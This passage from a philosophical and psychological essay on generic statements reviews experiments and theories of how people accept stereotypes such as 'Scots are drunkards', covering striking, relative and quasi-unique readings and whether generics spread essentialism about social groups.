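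| Prevalence in the group | Mean rating, dangerous quality | Mean rating, harmless quality |
|---|---|---|
| about 75% | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| about 50% | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| about 25% | −1.30 | −1.33 |

Prevalence mattered most by far. Danger made a reliable difference only at the middle level of prevalence, where it raised the rating by 0.14 on a scale six points long. This small effect is a little fragile. The test for whether danger's effect depended on prevalence gave a p-value of .043, just under the usual limit of .05, and .052 when the researchers left out the 28 students who had guessed something about the study's purpose.

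Hermans and colleagues suggest that people look to other considerations when prevalence alone doesn't make it clear whether to accept a generic. The generic is fairly easy to defend if three quarters of Toabos bite and fairly easy to reject if one quarter do. If half do, the decision is close enough for danger to change it. Leslie's account leads one to expect nearly the opposite, since it holds that danger matters most when few members of a group have the property.

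The lowest prevalence the study tested was about 25%, higher than in Leslie's own examples. The results still pose a difficulty for her account, because if very few cases are enough when a quality is dangerous, a quarter of the group should be more than enough, yet the students rated those generics between "rather unjustifiable" and "unjustifiable". However, they saw all three levels of prevalence in turn, which probably encouraged them to compare the numbers. They also judged each sentence against a table, while Leslie describes a quick habit that operates without one.

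Leslie's best reply is probably that striking generics require the other members of the kind to be disposed to have the quality, and nothing in the table suggested that the other Toabos were disposed to bite. A student who assumed that 25% of Toabos bite and the other 75% are gentle would be right to reject "Toabos bite". If that is how the students reasoned, the result is evidence that danger alone is not enough to make a generic acceptable, but the claim about very low prevalence remains untested for qualities that people think the whole kind is disposed to have.

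How much evidence people require for a generic also depends on what they are asked. At a prevalence of 50%, nearly everyone in the third experiment by Mirabile and colleagues called the generic true, while the Belgian students found it slightly unjustifiable on average. The materials also differed, but people may well accept a generic as true without thinking that the data justify concluding it. It is therefore safest to treat Cimpian's finding about weak evidence as a finding about what people will call true.

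Hermans and colleagues went on to compare five formulas for predicting the ratings. The simplest, prevalence in the group, accounted for 66% of the variation. One of the others came from Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz, two of the researchers behind the Galapagos experiments, who had proposed in 2020 that people combine a comparison between groups with the emotional impact of the quality:

[P(quality | group) − P(quality | other group)] / [1 − P(quality | other group)] × impact

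Impact is 1 for a harmless quality and higher for a dangerous one. If half of the Toabos and 30% of the Ackeps have the quality, the fraction is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or about 0.29, and danger increases it. When the quality is equally common in both groups, the fraction is zero and danger cannot raise it. This formula accounted for only 7% of the variation.

Prevalence in the group ranged over 50 points, but the two groups never differed by more than about 20, so the students had less reason to attend to the comparison. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend larger differences between the groups. They favour a theory that combines statistics with considerations such as danger. *Why boys cry and don't cry* (Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller, 2026) proposes a theory of this kind, in which people compare prevalence with a threshold that shifts with content and context.

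### A cause as well as a danger

The 2013 paper by Prasada, Khemlani and colleagues, whose ratings Ralston used against Leslie, suggests something else that the invented examples may lack. The researchers asked what sort of connection people see between a kind and a quality when they accept a generic. Earlier work had described two sorts, principled and statistical. In a principled connection, members have the quality because they are the kind of thing they are, as dogs have four legs. Leslie's majority generics, such as "barns are red", express a statistical connection.

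Striking generics such as "Sharks bite swimmers" fitted neither description. A three-legged dog seems to be missing something a dog should have, but nobody thinks that about a shark that never bites a swimmer, and most sharks don't bite swimmers. Prasada and colleagues found that people instead saw a causal connection, in which something about sharks makes them bite swimmers when they do.

This fits Leslie's condition about dispositions better than the idea that people accept these generics because they are alarmed. It could also explain why danger has had so little effect in the laboratory. Mirabile and colleagues told participants what the stag beetle's venom does to human skin, but not why 32% of the beetles have it. People who already know that mosquitoes pick up viruses by feeding on blood know of a cause that applies to every mosquito. An experiment could separate the two explanations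 by telling some participants that the venom comes from a gland that all the beetles have and others that it comes from a rare parasite. Half of each group would read about a harmless liquid instead of venom. If causes matter more than danger, participants told about the gland should accept the generic more readily than those told about the parasite, even when the liquid is harmless.

The same distinction would help explain why people accept "Scots are drunkards", since drunkenness is probably not alarming enough to make them generalise. A listener with a ready explanation of why Scots drink, such as whisky or long winters, might accept the stereotype without fearing Scots.

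### Invented animals and real people

Hardly any of the items in these experiments concern human groups. In the work on Jumpy the tick, the best-known human example is the right-handed Canadian, which is inoffensive. Hermans and colleagues chose aliens to keep existing stereotypes out of the experiment, and the student participants rated the aliens as slightly unhuman. Hermans and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that danger makes generics easier to accept only when the group is not human.

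Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, included invented human groups as well as invented animals. They found no statistically significant effect of danger on acceptance. Mirabile and colleagues doubted one of the exclusions, so they reanalysed the data. Cella and colleagues had left out some participants for answering in a different pattern from the rest, partly because those participants showed an effect of danger. With everyone included, danger raised acceptance as much as an increase of between four and five percentage points in prevalence would, which is similar to the result of the first Galapagos experiment.

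There is good evidence that people will call a generic true on weak evidence and draw strong conclusions from it, but much less evidence that danger makes them do so. The striking reading of a stereotype depends on the claim about danger, which has only modest experimental support even for beetles and aliens.

The better-supported finding also needs care when applied to real groups. People who estimated that 95% of lorches have purple feathers knew nothing else about lorches. Most people in Britain have met sober Scots, and few of these people would estimate that anywhere near 95% of Scots are drunkards after hearing the stereotype. To measure the stereotype's effect, an experimenter would have to ask people for their estimates before and after they hear it.

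## The quasi-unique reading and how it differs from the striking one

People seem only slightly more willing to accept a generic when the property it describes is dangerous, and drunkenness is not very alarming. People who accept "Scots are drunkards" may instead be comparing Scots with other nations. On this quasi-unique reading, the sentence means that Scots are distinctly more likely than other groups, such as the English, to be drunkards.

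Allaway and colleagues define the quasi-unique reading only briefly. They don't explain how a listener chooses the group to compare Scots with, or how large a difference has to be to count as distinct. They argue that "many" stereotypes have this reading, but they assume without testing that every stereotype in their study has both this reading and the striking one. They had participants choose between replies to stereotypes, but didn't ask them what they took the stereotypes to mean.

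### Three similar claims

"Only Scots are drunkards" is far stronger than the quasi-unique reading, because a single English drunkard would make it false. Hardly anyone would say it seriously, but the two claims are easy to confuse. Allaway and colleagues give "Only women are vain" as an example of what a stereotype implies, although by their own definition the quasi-unique reading of "women are vain" can be true even if many men are vain.

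"Scots are drunkards more often than the English are" is weaker. It is true whenever

P(drunkard | Scot) / P(drunkard | English) > 1

so 4.01% of Scots against 4% of the English would be enough. This ratio is one way to measure relative prevalence. The quasi-unique reading requires it to be distinctly above 1.

"A drunkard is probably a Scot" is a claim about the reverse conditional probability, P(Scot | drunkard), or cue validity. This depends on how many Scots there are as well as on how many of them are drunkards.

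To illustrate the differences, suppose that 6% of Scotland's 5.5 million people and 4% of England's 57 million people are drunkards. Scotland would then have 330,000 drunkards and England would have 2,280,000. The populations are roughly right, but the percentages are invented.

With these figures, "most Scots are drunkards" is plainly false, because 94% of them are not. The ratio is 1.5, so Scots are drunkards half as often again as the English. But Scots make up only about 12.6% of the drunkards in the two nations, because England has so many more people. The calculation in terms of odds is:

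P(Scot | drunkard) / P(English | drunkard) = 1.5 × (5.5 / 57) ≈ 0.14

If the two nations had equal populations, 60% of the drunkards would be Scots. With the real populations, if 4% of the English were still drunkards, about 41% of Scots would have to be drunkards for half of the drunkards to be Scottish.

A ratio of 1.5 also should barely change what anyone expects of a particular person. If you picked one Scot and one English person at random, they would be alike in about 90% of cases, nearly always because neither was a drunkard. Only the Scot would be a drunkard in just under 6% of cases, and only the English person in just under 4%.

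Official statistics don't establish the real ratio, because no agency counts drunkards. In health surveys, the share of adults who report drinking more than 14 units of alcohol a week has been fairly similar in Scotland and England in recent years. But deaths caused directly by alcohol have for decades been more common in Scotland relative to its population. The deaths could be cited for the quasi-unique reading and the surveys against it, though neither is a good measure of drunkenness. A person can drink 20 units a week without ever getting drunk, and people tend to understate their drinking in surveys. Deaths partly reflect how the heaviest drinkers drank many years ago, and also how poor and how ill they were.

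### Relative generics

The idea that some generics compare groups is much older than the 2023 paper. Ariel Cohen, whose probabilistic account also allows for generics that are true because most members have the quality, called the comparative ones relative generics. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, restate Cohen's condition. In simplified notation, with G for the group and F for the quality, it is:

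P(F | G and Alt(F)) > P(F | Alt(G) and Alt(F))

Alt(G) stands for the groups that listeners would naturally compare with G, such as the English and the Welsh. Alt(F) stands for the relevant range of qualities, which for drunkenness might include abstaining, drinking moderately and getting drunk regularly. The condition ignores anyone outside that range, so it would probably exclude babies in both nations.

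Ryu and colleagues describe this condition in terms of cue validity, which is confusing because the formula compares how common a quality is in different groups. With the invented figures, Scots satisfy Cohen's condition even though a drunkard is very unlikely to be a Scot.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga extends Cohen's account to stereotypes. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, argues that a sentence of the form "Gs are F" can express any of five claims:

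- universal: P(F | G) = 1, as in "dogs are mammals";
- absolute: P(F | G) > x, where x is at least 0.5, as in "dogs have four legs";
- relative: P(F | G) / P(F | other group) > y, where y is above 1, as in "dogs give birth to live young";
- unique capacity: P(G | F) = 1, as in "dogs have canine transmissible cancer", which only dogs get;
- capacity: P(F | G) > 0, as in "dogs are violent", if it means only that some are.

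With the invented figures, "Scots are drunkards" is false as a universal, absolute or unique capacity generic, and trivially true as a capacity generic. It is true as a relative generic if the context sets y below 1.5. The quasi-unique reading corresponds to the relative form with y well above 1, not to the unique capacity form, despite its name.

A high ratio is not enough to make a generic acceptable. Only natural-born American citizens can become president of the United States, so they are more likely to be president than anyone else, yet "natural-born American citizens are American presidents" is absurd. Stegenga answers that listeners would understand this sentence as a unique capacity generic, and that the sensible way to express it is "American presidents are natural-born citizens". This answer covers only qualities that no other group has. Suppose that two Scots in a million and one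 English person in a million swallow swords. The ratio is 2, but nobody would say that Scots are sword swallowers. So a comparison probably needs either a large difference in percentage points or some other reason to care about the quality.

Bernhard Nickel raised a different objection to relative generics. Suppose the Netherlands has more than its share of the world's best sailors, while most Dutch people sail worse than most French people. Read as a relative generic, "Dutch people are good sailors" could still be true, which seems wrong to Nickel. Stegenga doesn't share this intuition and points out that such sentences can be useful. A dancer from Kyiv who is told that Argentinians are good tango dancers can find good partners by going to Buenos Aires on holiday, even though the vast majority of Argentinians can't dance the tango well. But the sentence helps only because the dancer will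 meet a selected set of Argentinians, and it wouldn't help anyone guess whether the Argentinian in the next office can dance.

Stegenga also holds that a true generic needs, besides the right probabilities, facts about the group that make the quality more than an accident. Stegenga calls this condition naturalness. Many Russians have voted for someone named Vladimir, but this is an accident of recent politics. Good Russian ballet comes closer to meeting the condition because it has centuries of culture behind it. Stegenga admits that there is no scale of naturalness, and people will disagree about how much a stereotype needs. If the invented gap between Scots and the English came from a few years of cheap whisky, the ratio would be right, but "Scots are drunkards" would probably still be false on this theory.

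### How much people compare

Ryu and colleagues measured how prevalence and cue validity affect people's acceptance of the 84 generics from the 2013 survey by Prasada and colleagues. Online, 360 people rated the sentences from −3 (definitely reject) to 3 (definitely accept) and named the wider category they had compared the subject with. Another 96 people estimated prevalence or cue validity. For "ducks lay eggs", the prevalence question was how likely a duck is to lay eggs, from 0 to 100. The cue validity question was how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck, from −3 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely).

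The wider category makes a large difference. Many things that wear dresses are not dolls, but among toys a dress is a good sign of a doll. The cue validity of this item was 0.47 in the 2013 survey, which did not mention toys, and 2.00 when Ryu and colleagues mentioned them. Similarly, being a drunkard might seem a better sign of being a Scot to someone thinking only of Britain than to someone thinking of the whole world.

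For the 64 sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind, as opposed to ones like "dogs are mammals", acceptability (A) depended on prevalence (P) and cue validity (C) roughly as follows:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

The last term means that cue validity matters less as prevalence rises. An extra point of cue validity adds 0.96 to the rating at a prevalence of 20, but only 0.26 at a prevalence of 90. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) refitted the rule to the published ratings and obtained the same coefficients. Prevalence and cue validity together explain 55% of the variation in people's ratings.

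"Mosquitoes carry malaria" had a prevalence of 23.6, since people greatly overestimate how many mosquitoes are infected, and a cue validity of 2.26. The rule gives

−1.81 + 0.94 + 2.62 − 0.53 = 1.22

so it correctly predicts that people accept the sentence. With a cue validity of 0 it would have predicted a rating of −0.87, a rejection. But the actual rating was 2.26, about a point higher than predicted, which leaves room for danger, or for a known cause, to play a part.

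"Canadians are right-handed" had a prevalence of 72.2. If people had no idea whether a right-handed person was likely to be Canadian, C would be 0 and the rule would give −1.81 + 2.89 = 1.08, but the actual rating was −0.87. Ryu and colleagues noticed that people also rejected "teachers are female" and "engineers are male" despite high estimates of prevalence. They suggest that people may think of counterexamples more easily for human beings than for animals because they know more about human beings, or may avoid openly endorsing stereotypes. If either explanation is right, the rule will overestimate how readily people say they accept "Scots are drunkards".

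Participants accepted all 30 feature sentences with a cue validity above 1.3. These included the sentences about mosquitoes and malaria and about ticks and Lyme disease, which are standard examples of striking generics. Leslie explains their acceptance by danger, while the rule explains much of it by cue validity. Sentences about features that are both dangerous and high in cue validity can't show which explanation is right.

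Hoorens and colleagues give comparison an even larger role. On their theory, people judge a descriptive generic by comparing how common the quality is in the group with how common it is in another group. They consider the group on its own only when no other group comes to mind. On this theory, people can also take a generic to be mainly about the group or mainly about the quality. "Scots are drunkards" could answer "what are Scots like?" or "which people are drunkards?", and the second question seems more likely to invite a comparison.

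Experiments that give people exact figures have found a smaller effect of comparison than this theory suggests. In the study of alien groups by Hermans and colleagues, the average rating was 0.11 when the quality was about 20 percentage points more common in the named group than in the other group, −0.03 when it was equally common in both, and −0.15 when it was about 20 points less common in the named group. That range of about 40 points changed the rating by 0.26, whereas raising the prevalence in the named group from about 25% to about 75% changed it by 2.7.

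Differences of 20 points may have been too small to matter, but Mirabile and colleagues found that the other group mattered little even with differences as large as 92% against 20%. Their experiment used drawings of animals from two Galapagos islands. For harmless qualities, an extra percentage point on the other island lowered the rating only about a tenth as much as an extra point on the named island raised it. For dangerous qualities, the other island had an even smaller effect. Including the other island still improved the researchers' predictions, so participants were not ignoring it.

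These experiments may underestimate how much people compare groups in ordinary life, because the participants could see exactly how common each quality was. People in conversation don't know what share of Scots are drunkards, and may have only a vague impression that Scots drink more than the English.

### From a comparison to an exaggerated belief

In *Stereotypes* (2016), the economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed how a correct comparison can produce a mistaken estimate. They call a quality representative of a group if P(F | G) / P(F | other group) is high. In their model, representative qualities come to mind most easily, so people overestimate how common they are.

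With the invented figures, the ratio is 6/4, or 1.5, for being a drunkard and 94/96, or about 0.98, for not being one. Being a drunkard is therefore more representative of Scots than not being one, even though 94% of Scots are not drunkards. Someone who thinks of Scots by what sets them apart will think of drunkards too readily. Their original impression that Scots are drunkards more often than the English are could be quite accurate.

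Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz's formula divides the difference in how common a quality is between two groups by the largest difference possible. It then multiplies this fraction by the quality's impact, which is 1 if the quality is harmless and higher if it is dangerous. If 4% of the English and 6% of Scots are drunkards, the difference is 2 points out of a possible 96, so the fraction is 2/96, or about 0.02.

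The formula comes from the psychology of learning. An animal that hears a tone learns to fear it if a shock is more likely after the tone than without it, even if most tones aren't followed by one. It also learns the association more easily if the outcome is severe. Van Rooij and Schulz propose that people form generic beliefs similarly. Their formula also handles the sword swallowers, because a difference of one in a million gives a fraction close to zero, whatever the ratio.

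The formula only partly combines the two readings. It takes the comparison from the quasi-unique reading and the role of danger from Leslie, but it has no term for a disposition. It also gives danger no effect when the groups don't differ, whereas in Leslie's account danger has an effect even then.

Very rare qualities are a problem for the formula. If 1% of mosquitoes and no other insects carried a virus, the fraction would be 0.01. For "mosquitoes carry the virus" to score as high as a generic about a harmless quality that half of one group and none of the others have, the impact would have to be 50. But Mirabile and colleagues found that danger had less effect than ten extra percentage points of prevalence. People overestimate how many mosquitoes are infected, which would reduce the gap, but much of the formula's success would then depend on that mistake.

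### How the two readings come apart

| | Striking reading | Quasi-unique reading |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "Scots are drunkards" | Some Scots are drunkards and the others are disposed to be | Scots are distinctly more likely than, say, the English to be drunkards |
| Must the quality be harmful? | Yes | No |
| Does it matter how other groups behave? | No | Yes |
| Supporting evidence | A cause of drunkenness that Scots in general share | Comparable figures that show a clear gap between the nations |
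| Evidence against it | Scottish drunkards drink for reasons that other Scots don't share | The English are drunkards about as often |

One sober Scot is weak evidence against either reading. On the striking reading, that person may still have the disposition, and on the quasi-unique reading, one person hardly changes a percentage.

Either reading can be true when the other is false. If the gap between 6% and 4% were due entirely to unemployment in a few Scottish towns, the quasi-unique reading might be true, provided 1.5 is a large enough ratio, but the striking reading would be false, because most Scots would not share the cause. If all human beings were disposed to become drunkards, and equal shares of Scots and English people had done so, the striking reading would be true of Scots and of everyone else, but the quasi-unique reading would be false.

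"Argentinians are good tango dancers" also has one of these features without the other, since it makes a comparison but involves no danger. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" has both, since the virus is dangerous and most other insects don't carry it. "Canadians are right-handed" has neither, and people reject it. "Cars have radios" also has neither, but people accept it because nearly all cars have radios. So high prevalence can make a generic acceptable even when it fails on both readings.

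Leslie imagines fleas that carry the virus more often than mosquitoes do. Mosquitoes would still be dangerous, but they would no longer be the most frequent carriers. Stegenga, who discusses the case using malaria, normally takes "mosquitoes carry malaria" to mean that only mosquitoes do, which the fleas would make false. Stegenga replies that mosquitoes would still carry malaria more often than every comparison group except fleas, just as university students are youthful even though kindergarten children are younger. Alternatively, the sentence could then mean only that some mosquitoes carry malaria.

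Both replies are possible, but if theorists can switch to whichever of the five forms makes a sentence true, it becomes hard to find a counterexample to the probabilistic account. Leslie's explanation is simpler here because it lets the sentence mean the same thing before and after the fleas arrive.

Stegenga also rejects "Muslims are terrorists", but for a different reason from Leslie's. It is false that only Muslims are terrorists and obviously false that most Muslims are. Stegenga thinks the relative form is very likely false too, which leaves only the trivial claim that some Muslims are terrorists. The argument is weakest on the relative form, whose truth could vary with the country, the years and the comparison group. Leslie's answer, that Muslims in general have no disposition to terrorism, does not depend on any of these. Someone who relied on the comparison alone would have to concede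 the stereotype wherever the comparison held.

A generic can also involve a contrast between qualities. Almotahari argues in *Generic Cognition* that "Ks are F" is short for "Ks are F rather than" something else that the context supplies. "Peacocks have blue tails" normally means that they have blue tails rather than, for example, purple or green ones. Peahens' brown tails are too dull and forgettable to count. Among people fascinated by peahens, they would count, and the sentence would be false.

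For Scots, the contrast would be between being a drunkard and being something else, such as a wine connoisseur or a campaigner against alcohol, with no comparison to the English. This could help explain why sober Scots do so little to weaken the stereotype, since not being drunk is about as memorable as having a brown tail. But a listener who had just read about Scotland's temperance movement might find sober Scots memorable enough to count. Applying the reading to Scots is tentative, because Almotahari deliberately leaves aside Leslie's condition for striking qualities.

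Almotahari also gives a reason to doubt that a comparison between groups can make a generic true. Almotahari holds that "Danes are tall" and "Swedes have blonde hair" are false, although they sound true to many people and probably are true on a relative reading. In this account, people believe that a large majority of Danes are tall and wrongly express this statistical claim as a generic. In the same way, someone might believe that Scots are drunkards more often than the English and express this badly by saying "Scots are drunkards". The quasi-unique claim would then help explain why people say the sentence, but it would not be something the sentence means. Allaway and colleagues' definition does not settle this, because they describe the claim both as an interpretation of the stereotype and as something the stereotype implies.

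Both kinds of contrast could matter at once. In *Generics and Alternatives*, Kochari, Van Rooij and Schulz (2020) argue that three types of alternatives, including alternative features, affect how people interpret generics. They also found in experiments, as Mirabile and colleagues report, that people endorse a generic more readily when the quality is more common in the named group than in another. How people choose that other group outside the laboratory is still unknown.

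### What listeners conclude about other groups

If a speaker knows about both Scots and the English and calls only Scots drunkards, a listener may reasonably wonder why the speaker left out the English. One explanation is that the English are different. The listener could reach this conclusion even if the sentence's meaning doesn't involve the English.

A listener who infers that the English are not drunkards has gone further than the quasi-unique reading, "Scots are drunkards more often than the English", and is close to "only Scots are drunkards". The listener also has to assume that Scots are being contrasted with the English rather than the Irish, the Danes or anyone else.

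Hermans and colleagues cite research on dichotomous thinking. When a second group comes readily to mind, people tend to think of the two as opposites, so learning something about one group can produce the opposite belief about the other. When someone mentions Scots in Britain, listeners probably think first of the English. A listener in Japan might not think of any other group in particular.

### A weak claim in defence of a strong one

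Suppose a man at a dinner says that Scots are drunkards, and a guest from Glasgow objects that hardly anyone in her family drinks. He replies that he meant only that Scots are drunkards more often than the English. He could defend this if the invented figures of 6% for Scots and 4% for the English were real. But some of the guests will have understood him to mean that Scots in general tend to drink too much, and the figures are no evidence for that.

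Stegenga attributes such misunderstandings to the many claims that one generic can express. The speaker may intend a comparison while the listener hears a claim about most Scots. If so, the listener will overestimate the number of Scottish drunkards at least eightfold. Even when both have a comparison in mind, they may be thinking of different comparison groups or of a much larger or smaller difference. Stegenga sees the same shift in meaning in the experiment on lorches, where people accepted a generic when the trait's prevalence was low but inferred from the generic that it was high.

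People also tend to confuse a probability with its inverse. Someone who has accepted that Scots are drunkards may guess that a drunkard they find asleep in a doorway is a Scot. With the invented figures, the guess would be wrong about seven times in eight, assuming that each drunkard of either nation was equally likely to turn up there.

Stegenga, following Sterken, holds that the meaning of a generic remark depends on the speaker's intention and on what a competent listener would infer about that intention from their shared background. So the man at the dinner cannot settle what he meant just by announcing it afterwards. Stegenga imagines a sociologist who studies crime figures and a member of a racist organisation who make the same generic remark about a racial group. Listeners can reasonably take the sociologist to be comparing rates, and the racist to be describing what most members of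 the group are like by nature. The man's defence is believable if the guests had been discussing health statistics, but much less so if he had been telling jokes about drunken Scots.

An accurate and sincere comparison can still mislead. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that we should reject a stereotype that presents a difference in groups' behaviour as a difference in their dispositions, even when the figures behind it are correct. If unemployment caused the gap in drunkenness between Scots and the English, "Scots are drunkards" would suggest the wrong explanation even to a listener who understood it as a comparison. A speaker who wants to convey only the comparison can say that drunkenness is one and a half times as common in Scotland as in England, which names the other group and gives the size of the difference.

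## Whether the generic form itself spreads stereotypes

Someone might avoid saying "Scots are drunkards" by saying "many Scots are drunkards" instead. At the invented rate of 6%, Scotland would have 330,000 drunkards, so the new sentence is arguably true. But it still links Scots with drunkenness, and a listener may think no better of Scots than if they had heard the generic. If so, the harm comes from the content, and the grammar makes little difference. Some psychologists and philosophers think the grammar matters a good deal, because a generic suggests that the group is a distinct kind of people with its own nature, whatever quality the sentence ascribes to them.

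### How generics could spread essentialism

In Leslie's account, the passenger on the night train blames Scots for the fight because the passenger already thinks Scots share a nature. In *What a Loaded Generalization*, Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015) try to explain where such beliefs come from. People in different cultures sort animals in very similar ways, but they differ widely in which social groups they essentialise. Children must therefore learn from other people which groups to essentialise, and Wodak and colleagues propose that generics are an important means of passing these beliefs on.

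Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, describe how generics might lead children to essentialise social groups. By the age of two and a half, children can tell a generic such as "boys play baseball" from a remark about one boy. They also assume that speakers choose their words on purpose. A parent who says "boys play baseball" could have said "this boy" or "kids", so the child concludes that the parent regards boys as a real and distinct kind of person. Children already expect some social categories to mark deep differences between people, and generics help them work out which ones do. If this is right, "Scots are generous" could make a child essentialise Scots about as much as "Scots are drunkards".

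Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested the idea in 2012 with an invented group called Zarpies. Four-year-olds and adults looked through a picture book that introduced one Zarpie after another, each with some odd habit. The Zarpies differed in race, age and sex, so participants could not mistake them for a group they already knew. The text took one of three forms:

- a generic, such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees";
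- a sentence about one individual that named the group, such as "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees";
- a sentence about one individual that did not name the group, such as "This one sleeps in tall trees".

The researchers then asked, for instance, whether a child born to a Zarpie but adopted by someone else would take after the birth mother or the adoptive mother. Choosing the birth mother counted as an essentialist answer. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after reading generics than after reading either other version. In a further study, the researchers led parents to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms, and these parents more than doubled their use of generics when talking to their children about Zarpies. Parents who essentialise a group could therefore pass the belief on to their children by using more generics about it.

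Rhodes and colleagues review later experiments in which the effect lasted at least several days and began to appear before age three. It also appeared when the content should have worked against it. In one experiment, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because someone teaches them to paint the stripes. These children essentialised Zarpies more than children who heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie.

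Another experiment tried to remove the content. Some children heard one speaker say "Zarpies have striped hair" and another reply "No they don't!" Others heard the second speaker reply "No, *this* Zarpie has striped hair". Children essentialised Zarpies more after the first exchange, although it gave them no agreed fact about what Zarpies are like. This is good evidence that generics do more than convey information about a quality. However, it doesn't show that "most Zarpies" would have had a weaker effect. In the second exchange, one speaker also openly objected to generalising, which may have made the children more cautious.

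Studies of real families provide similar evidence. Parents who used a larger proportion of generics when talking about gender had children with more essentialist beliefs about gender, even when the researchers counted only generics that went against stereotypes, such as "girls play football". But parents who often think in terms of boys and girls probably also convey this in many other ways, such as through toys and clothes, so the correlation alone can't separate those influences from the effect of generics.

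If generics spread essentialism, even flattering ones could be harmful. Wodak and colleagues cite findings that people tend to look down on groups they strongly essentialise. They also describe an experiment in which children heard sentences such as "boys are good at this game". Both boys and girls then played worse and lost interest, especially after a setback, whether the sentence had praised their own group or the other. Wodak and colleagues connect this with the belief that ability is inborn, which makes failure look like proof of lacking it.

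### What a generic implies about a group's nature

Sally Haslanger argued in 2011 that a stereotype expressed as a generic can mislead even when the figures behind it are correct. She allows that her main example, "Blacks are violent", could be true in some sense, for instance if violence were a response to racist oppression. Even then, she argues, people should deny it, because it implies that something in the nature of black people makes them violent. Speakers rarely state this implication outright, so listeners rarely challenge it. If nobody objects, it becomes part of the common ground, the assumptions that everyone in a conversation takes for granted.

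The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, doubts that generics imply anything about natures in this way. Haslanger treats the claim about natures as a conversational implicature, something listeners must take the speaker to believe if the remark is to make sense as a helpful contribution. But listeners can make sense of "Blacks are violent" by supposing only that the speaker thinks being black is relevant to violence, not that the speaker has any view about natures. By comparison, "people with tonsils are violent" would be baffling unless tonsils had something to do with violence.

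Saul doubts that generics are special mainly because almost any mention of a group suggests that the group is relevant. A shopkeeper told Saul that "many Asian men are abusive to women" and that a friend's friend was Asian and abused his wife. Both statements may well be true, and similar ones would be true of men of any ethnic group. Neither is a generic, but both suggest that being Asian has something to do with the abuse.

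Rhodes and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment which also suggests that it matters which group a speaker chooses to mention. Children learned about two invented groups, Zarpies and Gorps, and then heard only that Zarpies are good at painting pictures. They concluded that Gorps are not good at it, but only when they thought the speaker knew about both groups. They seem to have reasoned from the speaker's not mentioning Gorps, so "many Zarpies are good at painting pictures" might well have had a similar effect.

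Saul is probably right about implicature, but listeners may add the claim about natures on their own. Neufeld and colleagues describe experiments in which Nadya Vasilyeva and others told children and adults about an unfamiliar group's habits in generic form. When nothing hinted at an outside cause, most participants explained the habits by something internal to the group's members, though this tendency weakened with age. When given clues to a social cause, even five- and six-year-olds readily used it in their explanations. Someone who hears "Scots are drunkards" may therefore assume that the cause lies in Scots themselves if they know nothing about Scotland, but perhaps not if they have just read about unemployment there.

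### Whether "many Scots" would be any better

Saul also objects to the design of the experiments, which compared "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" with "this Zarpie sleeps in tall trees". The sentences differ in grammar, but the first also suggests that far more Zarpies do it. If a whole group shares a strange habit, it is fairly reasonable to suspect that its members have something deeper in common. A fairer comparison would be with "many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies". Sentences about one individual may even discourage generalising. It would be odd to teach a child about cats by saying "this cat has a tail", because that suggests that other cats don't.

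Saul, Elena Hoicka and Rachel Sterken planned to test the missing comparison, and Hoicka and colleagues published results in 2021. According to Neufeld and colleagues, participants expected a new Zarpie to sleep in tall trees both after generics and after sentences with words such as "most", but neither wording made children or adults more essentialist. This counts against the view that generics increase essentialism, and also against Saul's suggestion that "most" might increase it too. But it is only one negative result against several positive ones, including a large preregistered experiment from 2021. The effect is probably real but may depend on how researchers measure essentialism.

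Rhodes and colleagues give another reason to doubt that quantifiers help. Adults often remember sentences with "all", "most" or "many" as generics, but not those with "some". Young children do this with a wider range of quantifiers. Someone who hears that many Scots are drunkards may therefore remember only that Scots are drunkards. If so, adding quantifiers to generics would do little to change what listeners believe.

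Anyone who accepts this defence concedes a good deal to Saul, because it makes "many Scots are drunkards" nearly as bad as the generic. Neufeld and colleagues add that if people tend to store quantified sentences as generics, it is unclear why spoken generics should be especially good at spreading stereotypes. They also cite the objection that people should then remember "some women are good at math" as "women are good at math", which would weaken the opposite stereotype, but this doesn't commonly happen. The finding about "some" answers part of this objection, but only for adults.

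In 2023, Gustavo Novoa and colleagues compared generic and quantified statements about American political parties. The computational linguist Ines Rehbein reports in *Americans are dreamers* (2025) that people could take either form to be universally true. Both forms also led to polarised political judgments, but quantified statements did so less, which suggests that adding a quantifier reduces the harm without removing it.

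Comparison with another group can also make a generic easier to accept than a sentence with "most". Rhodes and colleagues give an example in which 25% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support affirmative action. People reject "most Democrats support affirmative action" but accept "Democrats support affirmative action". This fits the quasi-unique reading. Comparison seems to matter more here than in the experiments on aliens and island animals, because Americans are used to contrasting the two parties, while nobody has reason to contrast Toabos with Ackeps. But "many Democrats support affirmative action" would probably be acceptable at 25% too, so the example doesn't show that only a generic can give an exaggerated impression of Democrats' support.

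### Generics about people and about animals

People may be more careful with generics about humans, because they know how much humans vary. Cella and colleagues tested this in the second of four preregistered studies. Each of the 213 American adults did one of the two tasks from the lorch experiment, with either invented animals or invented groups of people.

The gap between the evidence participants required to accept a generic and the prevalence they inferred from it was about as large for generics about people as for generics about animals. In a supplementary study without generics, participants expected the groups of people to vary more than the animals, but this sensible expectation seems to have made no difference once they read a generic. Their answers also did not depend on how much they wanted to make a good impression, as measured by a questionnaire. In a later study, participants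 were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a generic about people than one about animals when only 10% had the quality, but this difference did not appear consistently across the studies.

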